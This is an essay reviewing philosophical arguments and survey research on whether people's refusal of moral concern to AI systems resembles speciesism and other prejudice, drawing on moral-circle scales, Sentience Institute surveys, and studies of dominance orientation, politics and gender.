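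Loyalty to humanity also doesn't clearly exclude machines because of what they are made of. Grau discusses a thought experiment by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, in which we discover that half of all humans are made of silicon. Savulescu expects that we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but thinks we would still regard these people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being isn't genetic. A person loyal to humanity in this sense could accept humans made of silicon and still favor humans over a strange new AI.

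Another of Williams's arguments applies less well to machines than to animals. He says that the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue with us or ask us to justify ourselves. A man who thought this was the only moral question about women would already be prejudiced. But Williams adds that if aliens arrived who could answer back, anyone who still thought this way would have badly underestimated the problem. A machine that could understand and contest its treatment would be in the same position as the aliens. Whether a chatbot that produces arguments understands them is again a factual question.

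### Kagan on persons and species

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan offers a different defense. He thinks that most people aren't speciesists and instead give extra weight to persons, meaning beings who are rational and self-conscious. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of one of his lectures on an Oxford ethics blog, gives the example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody values less for it. But Superman also looks human and fights on our side, so the loyalty Williams describes would explain our reaction equally well.

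Some humans with severe mental disabilities are not persons in this sense, yet most people value them more than animals. Kagan therefore extends the extra weight to anyone who *could have been* a person, a view he calls modal personism. In *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015), Jeff McMahan questions whether this covers everyone it should. If someone was born without the genes needed for a brain that can support a person's mental life, it is unclear in what sense they could have been a person.

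Kagan also attacks Singer's main argument, which is that we should give equal consideration to like interests, and so to the equal interests of humans and animals. As Jaquet explains, the objection depends on what "like" means:

1. **Equal in their effect on well-being.** The principle then has apparent counterexamples. If two prisoners are equally miserable but only one is guilty, many people think the innocent one's pain matters more.
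2. **Alike in every morally relevant way.** The principle is then hard to deny, but the argument assumes that species is not morally relevant, which is what Singer set out to prove.

Singer chose the first meaning. He replied that equal consideration can justify punishing the guilty, since punishment deters crime and so protects future victims. Jaquet finds this unconvincing, because Kagan's point was that deserved suffering matters less, not that punishment is useful. Singer also argues separately for the principle. People differ in intelligence and strength, so human equality can't be a fact about their abilities. He calls it "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact", in a passage that *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes. Jaquet answers that a principle of equal consideration for *human* interests would explain human equality just as well.

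In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer also responds to Kagan's suggestion that we give more weight to members of any species whose typical adults are persons. Singer agrees that this isn't speciesism, but says that defenders of natural law ethics have long held this view and that critics have already answered it at length.

Jaquet has a simpler objection to speciesism, which is that it discriminates on the basis of a merely biological property. Skin color and eye color are merely biological because they imply nothing about a person's mind. A complex nervous system is not merely biological, because it may be what makes an animal able to feel. Extended to machines, this argument supports much the same conclusion as Bostrom's principle, that being made of silicon is no reason to discount a machine's pain, though it may be a reason to doubt that the machine feels any.

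Kagan's account, modal personism, only partly fits what people do. In the donation study by Caviola and colleagues, participants favored severely disabled humans over chimpanzees, as the account predicts. But they also favored dogs over pigs, and neither animal is a person. The choices between biological and digital humans in the 2026 substratism project fit even less well. Perfect digital copies of humans would be persons, so people who care about personhood should not protect one biological human over about 1,000 copies, unless they doubt that the copies have minds.

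### Do speciesism scales measure speciesism?

If rejecting an animal or a machine can rest on either a belief or a devaluation, a good questionnaire has to distinguish the two. The psychologist Jared Piazza argues that existing scales don't in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, a comment published in August 2026. For Singer, speciesism means treating individuals differently because of their species when their interests are equal, for example when a horse and a person would suffer the same amount of pain. Piazza finds that five of the six statements on the Speciesism Scale measure whether people approve of using animals. Only "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" comes close to a judgment about equality. Piazza cites a 2021 study of a Spanish version of the scale, which correlated so highly with a general measure of attitudes to using animals that the two were indistinguishable.

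Piazza's count is slightly harsh, since the statement on medical experiments also compares animals with humans. But the statements dropped from the original list of 27 support the criticism. Caviola and colleagues left out the statement that reducing pain in animals is as important as reducing it in humans, which is close to Singer's principle. They also dropped the statement closest to their own definition, that some beings matter more "just because they belong to a certain species", because it overlapped with another abstract statement. They wanted concrete statements as well, partly because people may reject speciesism in the abstract and still approve of hunting for sport.

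The same list shows how closely people link facts and values. The statement that a pig can suffer less than a human baby is purely factual, yet it was tied to the speciesism factor more strongly than three of the six statements in the final scale were (its factor loading was .598). Leaving factual statements out of the scale therefore doesn't remove the influence of factual beliefs on the answers.

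As a remedy, Piazza proposes statements about specific inequalities, such as "It is more wrong for fishing companies to kill whales than sharks." Someone might agree with this example only because they think whales suffer more, so it has the same weakness. Piazza also praises experiments from 2022 in which Caviola and other colleagues varied the mental capacities of the humans and animals whom participants could save. People often favored the humans even when the capacities were equivalent. A questionnaire could use this method by stating that a whale and a shark would suffer equally, then asking whether one death is worse.

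A separate problem is that the speciesism scale may overlap with the scale for social dominance orientation (SDO). Agreeing with the SDO item "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" or the speciesism item "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" means endorsing a ranking. If the two scales partly measure the same thing, the correlation of .42 between them overstates how closely speciesism and SDO are related.

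A rough calculation suggests that this one statement can't have inflated it by much. The six statements have an internal consistency of .81, which implies that they correlate with one another at about .415 on average. For the whole scale to correlate with SDO at .42, each statement must correlate with SDO at about .30 on average. Suppose the ranking statement reaches .50. The other five then average .26, and a scale made of those five would have this correlation with SDO:

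(5 × .26) ÷ √(5 + 20 × .415) ≈ .36

The substratism scale contains nearly the same ranking statement about artificial beings, but its correlation with SDO was only .16, so ranking language alone doesn't produce a strong correlation.

Given Piazza's criticism, the higher figure may mostly show that people who like hierarchy approve of exploiting animals, not that they would discount an animal's pain when it equals a human's. Approval of use is also a poor basis for comparing animals with machines, because almost everyone thinks it is fine to use a computer. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to ask the same questions about equal interests for both.

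### Two people with the same rating

Suppose Maya and Tom both give an AI the lowest possible score for moral concern. Maya thinks it has no feelings. Tom thinks it probably does, but doesn't care because it is made of silicon.

| Question | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| How much moral concern does this AI deserve, from 1 to 7? | 1 | 1 |
| How likely is it to feel pain? | 1% | 80% |
| If it felt pain exactly as a person does, how much would that pain matter? | As much as the person's | Much less |
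| Does an exact digital copy of a person count as much as the original? | Yes, if it feels anything | No, whatever it feels |

The first question can't distinguish Tom from Maya. The second can, but it would fail to identify someone who both doubts that machines feel and wouldn't care if they did. The third reveals the devaluation because it holds the facts constant and leaves only worth to be judged. The statement "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" doesn't reliably reveal it, because Tom would agree and so might Maya, if she is thinking only of unfeeling machines.

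The philosophical positions also differ on the digital copy. Seth would doubt that a simulation running on an ordinary computer feels anything. On Kagan's view, a copy that really was rational and self-conscious would be a person, with a person's standing. Someone who shares Williams's loyalty might or might not accept the copy as one of us, depending on how human its life seemed.

All this assumes that people accept what the question tells them to imagine. Seth himself objects to such questions because, he writes, it is hard to learn about the real world by "just imagining" things we have good reason to think impossible. Survey participants may have the same reservation without saying so. The low consciousness ratings in the third experiment by De Freitas and colleagues can't show whether they do, because participants were given details only about how the robots looked and behaved.

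Doubt of this kind could explain a great deal, but it would have to be extreme to explain choosing one biological human over 1,000 digital copies. Suppose someone values a feeling copy as much as a human and thinks that either all the copies feel or none do. If p is the probability that they feel, saving the copies is worth 1,000 × p human lives, so this person would prefer the one human only if p were below 1 in 1,000. Some people may be that sure the copies feel nothing. Others may not multiply the number of lives by the probability at all, or may think that losing a copy matters less because an identical one could replace it.

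Researchers can test whether doubt about the copies' feelings explains the choice by asking people afterward how likely they thought it was that the copies could really feel pain. If people who were certain still favor the biological human, doubt can't be their reason. The fairest test of a shared prejudice would be whether racism and SDO predict the choices of the people who were certain, rather than everyone's overall rating of AI.

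## Whether people who value animals also value machines

If people exclude both animals and machines from the moral circle because they want a hierarchy, those who include animals should be more willing than others to include machines. National surveys by the Sentience Institute suggest that they are. But the link seems weak. In one detailed analysis, concern for robots was more closely related to people's views on AI rights than to their concern for refugees or chimpanzees.

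The image of a moral circle suggests that people extend their concern outward in rings, from family to neighbors, strangers, chimpanzees, chickens and perhaps, finally, machines. In a strict version, everyone adds beings in the same order, so anyone who cares about robots already cares about chickens and refugees. In a looser version, people who care about the beings in one ring are just more likely to care about those in the next.

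Alternatively, people might care about different things. One person might care about animals and forests and another about human strangers, without either caring about a wider range of things. Concern for animals would then be a poor predictor of concern for machines.

The shared-prejudice view depends on at least the looser version of the rings being true. The profiles better fit the view that bias against AI is separate, though that view is also compatible with a weak link.

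### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Expansiveness*, turned the image of the circle into a questionnaire. People place each of 30 entities in one of four zones, and each zone earns points:

- inner circle of moral concern: 3
- outer circle: 2
- fringes of moral concern: 1
- outside the moral boundary: 0

The entities include relatives, outsiders, villains, animals, plants and ecosystems. The points add up to a total between 0 and 90, and a higher total means a wider moral circle.

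The original list has no machines. Pauketat and Anthis used a 12-entity version that includes a robot and an AI, and their participants averaged about 17 out of a possible 36.

Two people can have the same total score for moral concern and still disagree about who matters more. If Ana gives a refugee 3 points and a chimpanzee 1, while Ben gives the refugee 1 and the chimpanzee 3, both score 4. Researchers have to look at the separate ratings to find out whether concern for animals goes with concern for machines.

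### Where robots fall in the factor analysis

Pauketat and Anthis ran a factor analysis of 38 questions, including the 12 placements and questions about AI minds, fairness toward AIs and AI rights. Six factors described the answers best. The placements relate mainly to three, which the researchers call Comfortable Expansion, Novel Expansion and Practical Consideration. The last consists mostly of support for AI rights and fairness toward AIs.

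The numbers in the table are loadings, which show how closely the answers to one question follow a factor when the other factors are held constant. The researchers treated loadings of .35 or more as meaningful.

| Entity | Comfortable Expansion | Novel Expansion | Practical Consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | .78 | −.05 | −.04 |
| Neighbor | .70 | −.09 | −.06 |
| Charity worker | .70 | −.03 | .01 |
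| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Murderer | .43 | −.03 | .01 |
| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Coral reef | .27 | .29 | .04 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |
| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| Family member | .13 | −.11 | .00 |

Refugees, chimpanzees and chickens load on the same factor. People who placed refugees high tended to place chimpanzees high too, as research on speciesism and ethnic prejudice would predict. Robots and AIs barely load on this factor and instead group partly with apple trees and partly with support for AI rights.

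This supports the separate-bias view, but it doesn't mean that concern for animals and concern for robots are unrelated. Chimpanzees and chickens also load weakly on Novel Expansion, which connects them to the machines. If we assume that the factors are uncorrelated with each other, we can estimate the correlation between two placements by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products. For the chimpanzee and the robot, the three factors in the table give:

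(.57 × .13) + (.26 × .35) + (.09 × .37) ≈ .20

The other three factors reduce this slightly, to .19. The same method gives about .19 for the chicken and the robot, .07 for the refugee and the robot, and .38 for the refugee and the chimpanzee. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because factors that describe moral concern tend to correlate positively with one another.

A correlation of .19 means that about 56 in 100 people in the upper half on concern for chimpanzees would also be in the upper half on concern for robots. This correlation is close to the .18 that the shared-prejudice view predicts between speciesism and bias against AI. However, that prediction depends on social dominance orientation (SDO) causing the link, and in this survey SDO predicted neither the width of people's moral circles nor their exclusion of AIs. The link more likely comes from empathy or a habit of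 giving high ratings.

### How far one sample can carry this

The difference between chimpanzees (.57) and robots (.13) on the first factor is too large to put down to chance in a sample of 283. The finer details are much less certain. Robots only just pass the .35 threshold on Novel Expansion, and another sample of the same size could easily put them below it. The six-factor model also fit only moderately well, with a Tucker-Lewis index of .88, when researchers usually look for at least .90.

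The grouping of robots with apple trees may partly be an artifact of factor analysis, which tends to group questions that people answer at a similar level, even if the questions have little in common. Most people probably place apple trees, robots and AIs far from the center, and with only four zones to choose from, their answers cluster in the outer ones. If almost everyone puts family members in the inner circle, those answers vary too little for a factor to describe, which may explain why family members load on no factor.

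Robots and AIs unsurprisingly load on Practical Consideration, since every other question in that factor is about AI. If the survey had asked about animal rights, chimpanzees and chickens might have formed a factor with those questions.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the answers of 1,510 Prolific users and a nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults to the same questionnaire. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but showed less moral concern for it, averaging 2.51 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 2.94 in the representative sample.

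Demographic differences explained only about 4% of that gap, so adjusting for them wouldn't remove it. A lower average doesn't necessarily change how attitudes are related, but if more Prolific users give machines the lowest rating, range restriction will make any link with concern for animals look weaker than it is.

Three other results from the 2022 survey help to fill in the picture:

- **Total scores.** People with wider moral circles supported AI rights policies somewhat more (r = .30) and excluded AIs somewhat less (r = −.26). Even these correlations are slightly inflated, because the total includes the robot and the AI. Support for AI rights policies and exclusion of AIs correlated with each other at −.81.
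- **Donations.** Participants could give part of a $2 bonus to charity, and most of the money went to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. People who gave more were slightly more supportive of AI rights policies (r = .13) and excluded AIs slightly less (r = −.15). Pauketat and Anthis see this as a hint that concern may carry over from animals to AIs, or in the other direction, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variance.
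- **Age.** Participants aged 18 to 25 gave the feelings of future AIs a value of 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.84 among those aged 58 to 76. The two groups' moral circles did not differ significantly in width.

The age difference is the clearest sign of separate profiles, because younger people seem more open to machines without being more open to everything else. However, the oldest group had only 22 people, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

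### The national surveys

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey avoids some of these problems by using larger samples that match the American adult population on age, sex, income, education and other characteristics. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, conducted in late 2021 with 1,232 participants. They rated the same two statements about AIs (sentient AIs or AIs in general), animals and the environment: that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, and that their welfare is among the most important social issues in the world.

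People who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a general widening of the moral circle.

It could also come from a habit of agreeing with every statement, since agreeing with any of the statements about animals or the treatment of AIs counts as concern. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but one of their results suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. People also expressed support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids by agreeing with similarly worded statements, yet that support was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AIs. If a habit of agreeing produced all the correlations, this one should have been positive too, unless a real negative link canceled it out.

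The survey's treatment of "no opinion" answers probably also makes the link look weaker than it is. About 17% of answers to the statements on the treatment of AIs were "no opinion", compared with 4% for animals, and the researchers counted these answers as the midpoint of the scale. Someone with strong views on animals and none on AI therefore appears neutral about AI, which pulls the correlation toward zero.

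In 2021, vegans gave AIs more moral consideration than meat-eaters did, but this finding may be based on only about six vegans. That estimate assumes a similar share of vegans to the representative 2024 sample, where they made up 0.5% of participants, or about five people. With more vegans, the difference would be good evidence of a connection, because veganism involves what people do and not just how they answer questions. In the smaller 2022 survey, diet made no difference to exclusion of AIs.

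People low in substratism also gave AIs more consideration, although the two statements that measured substratism overlap with the outcome, as they did in the 2022 survey. People who read or watched more about AI showed more concern for AIs, but owning a robot or AI device made no difference.

Many people were concerned for machines but also believed that machines should serve humans. Pauketat and colleagues found that, among people with an opinion in 2021, 75% thought sentient AIs deserve respect and 80% thought AIs should be subservient to humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 55% must have held both views. Similarly, many people object to cruelty to animals but see nothing wrong with owning a horse.

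### How attitudes have changed since 2021

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2021 results with two surveys from 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to the *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), but the newest published results are from November and December 2024.

| Measure | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
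|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48% | 45% | – |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| Belief that some existing AIs are sentient | – | 19% | 17% |
| Average moral concern for 11 kinds of AI (1 to 5) | – | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| Average mind perception (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 48.6 | 45.6 |

The averages for 2021 and 2023 combine the published figures for individual questions. The 2024 averages are unweighted, meaning that researchers did not adjust them to match the population exactly, but weighting makes little difference in that sample.

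People credited AIs with somewhat more mind in 2023 than in 2021, but by late 2024 the average had returned to its 2021 level. Moral concern rose slightly between 2021 and 2023, from 3.33 to 3.43 for exact digital copies of human brains, and then stayed level. Anthis and colleagues found significant increases for ten of the 11 kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), an earlier report on the same data, found only nine significant changes among 93 comparisons, and animal-like companion robots were the only specific kind of AI that showed one.

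Support for a ban on sentient AI has grown more steadily, but it is weak evidence of whether people care for machines, because some people may want a ban to spare future AIs from suffering and others to protect humans.

In 2023, people still rated animals and the environment well above sentient AIs when judging what deserves to be in the moral circle. About a quarter of the variation in ratings depended on which of the three they were rating, almost the same share as in 2021. This gap in averages is compatible with a positive correlation between concern for animals and concern for AIs, because people who care more than others about animals could also care more than others about AIs and still rate animals far higher.

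People are more willing to include AIs in the moral circle when told that the AIs are sentient, but many still don't. In 2023, 36% of one sample thought that AIs in general deserve a place in the moral circle, compared with 45% of another sample asked about sentient AIs. Support for legal rights was 27% for AIs in general and 38% for sentient ones. Doubts about whether machines feel anything therefore explain part of the reluctance to include them. Some of the remaining reluctance may come from people who didn't accept the idea of a sentient machine.

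The 2023 ratings of different AIs also suggest that people rank machines partly by how human they seem:

| Kind of AI | Average moral concern (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.43 |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.34 |
| Human-like retail robots | 3.11 |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.10 |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.07 |
| AI personal assistants | 3.02 |
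| Complex language algorithms | 2.90 |
| Machine-like factory robots | 2.78 |
| AI video game characters | 2.46 |

People show more concern for digital copies of human brains than for digital copies of animals, much as they rank humans above animals in studies of speciesism. A shop robot that resembles a human gets about as much concern as an exact digital copy of an animal, although if either has an inner life, it is more likely to be the copy. So at least part of the ranking people apply to living beings seems to carry over to machines. But these are averages, so they don't show whether the most speciesist people also make the sharpest distinctions between machines.

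### Below an ant

In 2025, Ladak and colleagues published a study of how people perceive the minds and moral status of 14 AIs and 12 other entities. On average, participants rated each of the AIs lower than an ant as a being that can be wronged. If the moral circle did widen in rings, these ratings would put those AIs farther out than ants.

This helps explain how concern for animals could in principle lead to concern for machines but still predict it poorly. If people include AIs in their moral circle only after ants, someone can extend theirs from humans to chimpanzees, pigs and chickens and still be far from including a chatbot. Only people with the widest circles would include machines, and everyone else would rate machines low regardless of how they feel about chimpanzees. The correlation would then be weak even if everyone added beings in the same order.

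Looking at the people who do include machines would be a better way to distinguish rings from profiles. If the rings are real, nearly all of these people should also include chickens and ants. If people have separate profiles, a fair number should place a robot above a chicken. Researchers could check this with existing individual answers to the Moral Expansiveness Scale.

### People who put nature before outsiders

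Even among living beings, many people don't extend moral concern to all humans before animals. In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (2021), Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos report three studies with 985 participants, more than a third of whom valued animals and nature above human outgroups, such as members of marginalized groups. The moral circles of these "tree-huggers" were no wider overall, since their total scores matched those of the "human-lovers", who put outgroups first. The tree-huggers were more inclined than the human-lovers to attribute mental capacities to animals and less inclined to attribute them to human outgroups.

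Studies of ecological dominance orientation suggest the opposite. The psychologist Fatih Uenal developed this concept with Sidanius and other colleagues to describe a preference for a world in which humans rank above animals and the rest of nature. The studies, with 2,407 participants in total, support the idea of a common hierarchy, in which people who want some human groups to dominate others also tend to want humans to dominate animals and the rest of nature.

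The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about which of two things a person values more and the other is about whether two attitudes correlate. Suppose concern for outgroups and concern for nature vary equally from person to person, but concern for outgroups is 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. If the two correlate at .40, about 34% of people will still value nature more. If they don't correlate at all, about 38% will. The finding that a third of people put nature first is therefore very weak evidence about the size of the correlation.

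The matching totals are also weaker evidence for separate profiles than they look. When two ratings vary equally from person to person, their difference is uncorrelated with their sum, regardless of how the ratings correlate with each other. Two groups divided by which rating is higher should therefore have about the same average total.

Rottman and colleagues provide good evidence against the strict version of the rings, since a third of people is too many to treat as exceptions. The work on ecological dominance still supports the looser version, as do the loadings of refugees and chimpanzees on the same factor. But the work on ecological dominance is limited because it relies on what people say about hierarchy in general. Someone may favor equality in the abstract and still put a forest before a refugee when asked to place each of them.

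Neither project included machines. People who put nature first might prefer natural things and reject machines as artificial, or they might readily see minds in many things, including robots. The 2022 survey offers a little evidence against the first possibility, because people who placed apple trees closer to the center tended to place robots closer too. It gives only limited support to the second. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to animals and machines saw more mind in the AIs of 2021 and valued those AIs' feelings more, but this tendency did not predict whether they thought fairness should apply to AIs.

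## Whether people see machines as low-status, threatening or powerful

Most people rank animals below humans, but where they rank machines is less clear. Some may see AI as a class of servants, others as a danger to their way of life, and others as a tool of rich companies. Prejudice against one kind of group doesn't always go with prejudice against another, so each view should lead different people to reject AI.

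There is some evidence that people see machines as low-status, as threatening and as powerful. But most of it is about whether people like or use AI, and someone can enjoy using a machine while thinking that it doesn't count morally.

### Two motives and three clusters

Duckitt and Sibley distinguished two motives for prejudice, social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). Psychologists call this Duckitt's dual-process model of prejudice. Dhont and colleagues name immigrants as typical targets of prejudice based on SDO, and feminists and environmentalists as typical targets of prejudice based on RWA.

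Social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) together account for about 40 to 50% of the variance in prejudice, more than either does alone. A survey that measures only SDO could therefore find no link with attitudes to AI even if people high in RWA strongly rejected AI.

Duckitt's model starts from motives. The psychologists Robin Bergh and Mark Brandt started from the targets, because they thought earlier researchers had chosen target groups too haphazardly to map prejudice as a whole. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Bergh explains that they used about 40 groups, based on earlier research in which people named whatever types of people came to mind. Participants rated how warm or cold they felt toward each group. Bergh and Brandt (2021), in *Mapping Principal Dimensions of Prejudice in the United States*, report three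 clusters:

- **Marginalized groups**, such as Muslims, Black people, poor people and gay men. This was the broadest cluster.
- **Privileged and conservative groups**, such as upper-class people, jocks and Republicans.
- **Unconventional groups**, such as atheists.

Jaeger notes that this research also found some evidence of misanthropy, a general negativity toward all kinds of groups. A misanthrope might be cold toward AI however they saw it. Other people's attitude toward AI depends partly on which cluster it most resembles.

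In seven studies published in 2016, Bergh and three colleagues asked whether people look down on marginalized groups because those groups are outsiders or because they have little status and power. The studies included national samples of 9,907 and 4,037 people. Women and overweight people who scored high on generalized prejudice also devalued their own groups, so group membership alone can't explain it. Personality predicted prejudice against low-status groups far better than prejudice against high-status ones.

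Much of the case for a shared prejudice rests on experiments in which people treat robots as an outgroup. If the general factor is mainly about low status, these experiments aren't enough to show that it extends to machines. People would also have to see machines as inferior.

### What each view of AI predicts

| How people see AI | Most similar cluster | Who should reject AI most | Expected link with racism |
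|---|---|---|---|
| A servant class | Marginalized groups | People high in SDO | Positive |
| A threat to custom and safety | Unconventional groups | People high in RWA | Positive |
| A tool of powerful firms | Privileged groups | Egalitarians, who score low on SDO | None or negative |

The last row assumes that humans stay in charge. People high in SDO also resent competitors, so they might turn against AI if they expected it to rise above humans or take their own group's place. The correlation found between resistance to automation and antipathy toward immigrants fits this kind of rivalry.

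Rejecting AI can mean objecting to particular uses of it or denying that AI systems themselves deserve moral consideration, and *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) treats these as separate questions. If people see AI as a servant class, those higher in social dominance orientation (SDO) should be more likely to deny it moral standing, but not necessarily to avoid using it.

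People who see AI as a tool of powerful firms may associate it with power rather than low status. Resenting a company is a good reason to avoid its chatbot, but not to think that the chatbot's pain, if it had any, wouldn't matter.

### Could opposite reactions cancel out?

If people disagree about what AI is, a weak overall correlation could hide two strong ones. Suppose a share p of people see AI as a servant class, and that among them SDO correlates with rejection at .43, its average correlation with speciesism. Suppose everyone else sees AI as a tool of the powerful, and that among them the correlation is −.43. If the two groups have the same averages and spread on both measures, the overall correlation is:

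.43 × p − .43 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is .50. When p is about .69, it is .16, the correlation Pauketat and Anthis found between SDO and substratism. So the shared-prejudice view could be right about most people even though SDO looks almost irrelevant in the whole sample.

Researchers could use data they already have to check whether opposite reactions are canceling out. If they are, rejection of AI would vary more among people with very high or very low SDO scores than among people with average scores. With p at .69, the standard deviation of rejection would be about a third larger among people two standard deviations from the average on SDO than among those at the average.

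Such strong cancellation seems unlikely for substratism, because disliking AI companies gives people no reason to agree that artificial beings always count for less than humans. More plausibly, SDO makes no difference among people who see AI as a tool of the powerful. An overall correlation of .16 would then mean that about 37% of people see AI as a servant class.

### What people associate with AI

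Language offers some evidence about how people see AI. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, analyzed English text using word embeddings, which give similar lists of numbers to words used in similar contexts. They checked whether terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "robot" were closer to words for one group or its opposite. They also used 30 language models to estimate which words best fill a gap in a sentence.

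The table combines the two methods. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, and by convention .2 is small and .5 is medium.

| AI is more closely associated with | Effect size |
|---|---|
| White than non-white people | .36 |
| High than low competence | .33 |
| Rich than poor people | .27 |
| Men than women | .25 |
| Young than old people | .15 |
| High than low warmth | −.03 (not significant) |

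Two small experiments with Chinese participants (99 and 97 people) also linked AI with competence and with the advantaged groups. In a final study, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which occupations would benefit from AI and which it would replace. Across 65 occupations, prestige correlated at .71 with being judged likely to benefit. Physicians and professors were near the top, and cleaners and drivers were near the bottom.

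These results fit the view of AI as a tool of the powerful better than the view of AI as a servant class. According to the theory behind the study, people tend to see high-status groups as competent. But a butler or a pocket calculator can be highly competent without having high status. The associations may also reflect who builds AI. Most developers are young men, so text about AI will often mention young men, whatever its writers think of the machines. Wang and colleagues also couldn't separate attitudes to robots from attitudes to chatbots, or tell whether rich or poor people associate AI with wealth.

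If people picture AI as White, someone prejudiced against Black people has no racial reason to look down on it, which is a problem for any simple link between racism and the rejection of AI. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) is about this perception. The Russell Sage Foundation's project description, *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes*, outlines survey experiments on whether people see AI as White and whether this is related to their trust in it and their beliefs about job losses. Scientific American reports that studies often disagree about whether people perceive robots with bodies as having a race at all.

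### Politics and the uses of AI

If people see AI mainly as a tool of powerful firms, the left should like it less than the right. Some British evidence fits this. Perez and Dutta (2025) found in the British Social Attitudes survey that people with right-wing views were more inclined to see benefits across a range of AI applications. The survey's long-standing left-right scale uses questions about redistribution and whether big business benefits owners at workers' expense, so it comes close to measuring attitudes toward powerful firms.

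People with less power also seem warier of AI. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (2025), AI now influences what medical care people receive and who gets hired. People who expect these decisions to hurt them have a practical reason to dislike AI, whether or not they are egalitarian.

This political pattern may be growing stronger in the United States. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which attitudes to AI were dividing along party lines. The study was about policy, such as retraining workers whose jobs disappear, so it shows little about views of AI's moral standing.

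The evidence on moral standing points the other way. In the 2022 survey by Pauketat and Anthis, conservatives were slightly more inclined than liberals to exclude AIs from moral consideration, although the effect narrowly missed significance after correction. People on the right could like AI's uses and also deny it moral standing if they tended to see it as a useful servant. But the two surveys covered different countries in different years, and the effect on moral standing may not be real. Testing this explanation would require asking the same people both kinds of questions.

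Findings on SDO are inconsistent. Jovančević and colleagues suggested that people high in SDO might dislike AI because it could help narrow inequalities, for instance by giving everyone a cheap tutor. Among their German participants, those with higher SDO scores were less likely to value ChatGPT as a personal assistant (standardized coefficient −.23). This fits their suggestion and counts against the idea that people who like hierarchy enjoy having a digital servant. In their larger Serbian sample, however, women with higher SDO scores were more positive about AI.

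### Authoritarians and order

Under the dual-process model, people high in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) should reject AI when it seems to threaten order, but not when it enforces order. Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *AI Takeover… doesn't sound that bad!*, surveyed 1,027 Germans online before ChatGPT appeared and found that authoritarian people were ambivalent about AI. As Jovančević and colleagues summarize the results, authoritarianism had a strong positive relationship with attitudes to AI surveillance and a small positive effect on attitudes to self-driving cars. The approval of surveillance fits the model, because surveillance protects the order that authoritarians value.

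A chatbot that will talk about anything is more of a threat to convention. In the study by Jovančević and colleagues, Serbian men (.32) and Germans (.22) who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) were more worried that ChatGPT harms people's thinking. Serbian women with higher RWA scores were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity (.13). The second, smaller Serbian sample showed no such links.

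The research on ChatGPT supports the threat view more directly than the other two. That view also fits the finding that substratism is related to how threatening people find AI. But the support is modest, because the statistical models were exploratory and fearing a machine is not the same as denying it moral standing.

### Men, women and machines

Gender offers another way to compare the predictions, since men tend to score higher on SDO than women. If people see AI as a servant class, men should be readier than women to deny it moral standing, but if they see it as a tool of the powerful, women should like it less than men do.

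Some findings fit the second prediction. Wang and colleagues cite research in which women were more likely than men to avoid generative AI. In the larger Serbian sample, men's attitudes to AI were more positive than women's by about 0.22 standard deviations, and women were more worried than men, by 0.38 standard deviations, that ChatGPT harms people's thinking.

In the German sample, both differences were reversed. Women were more positive about AI by 0.39 standard deviations, and men were more worried about its effects on thinking by 0.46. That sample had only 70 men and 42 women, recruited through social media and survey websites, so it may not represent Germans in general. A gap in attitudes can also reflect familiarity or work experience instead of a wish for equality. Men and women in the 2022 survey denied AIs moral standing to about the same degree.

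### "Clanker" and the robot skits

In the summer of 2025, "clanker" spread through TikTok and Instagram as an insult for robots. The word refers to the clanking sound of metal. According to Prospect, it first appeared in the 2005 Star Wars video game *Republic Commando*, in which soldiers use it for enemy battle droids.

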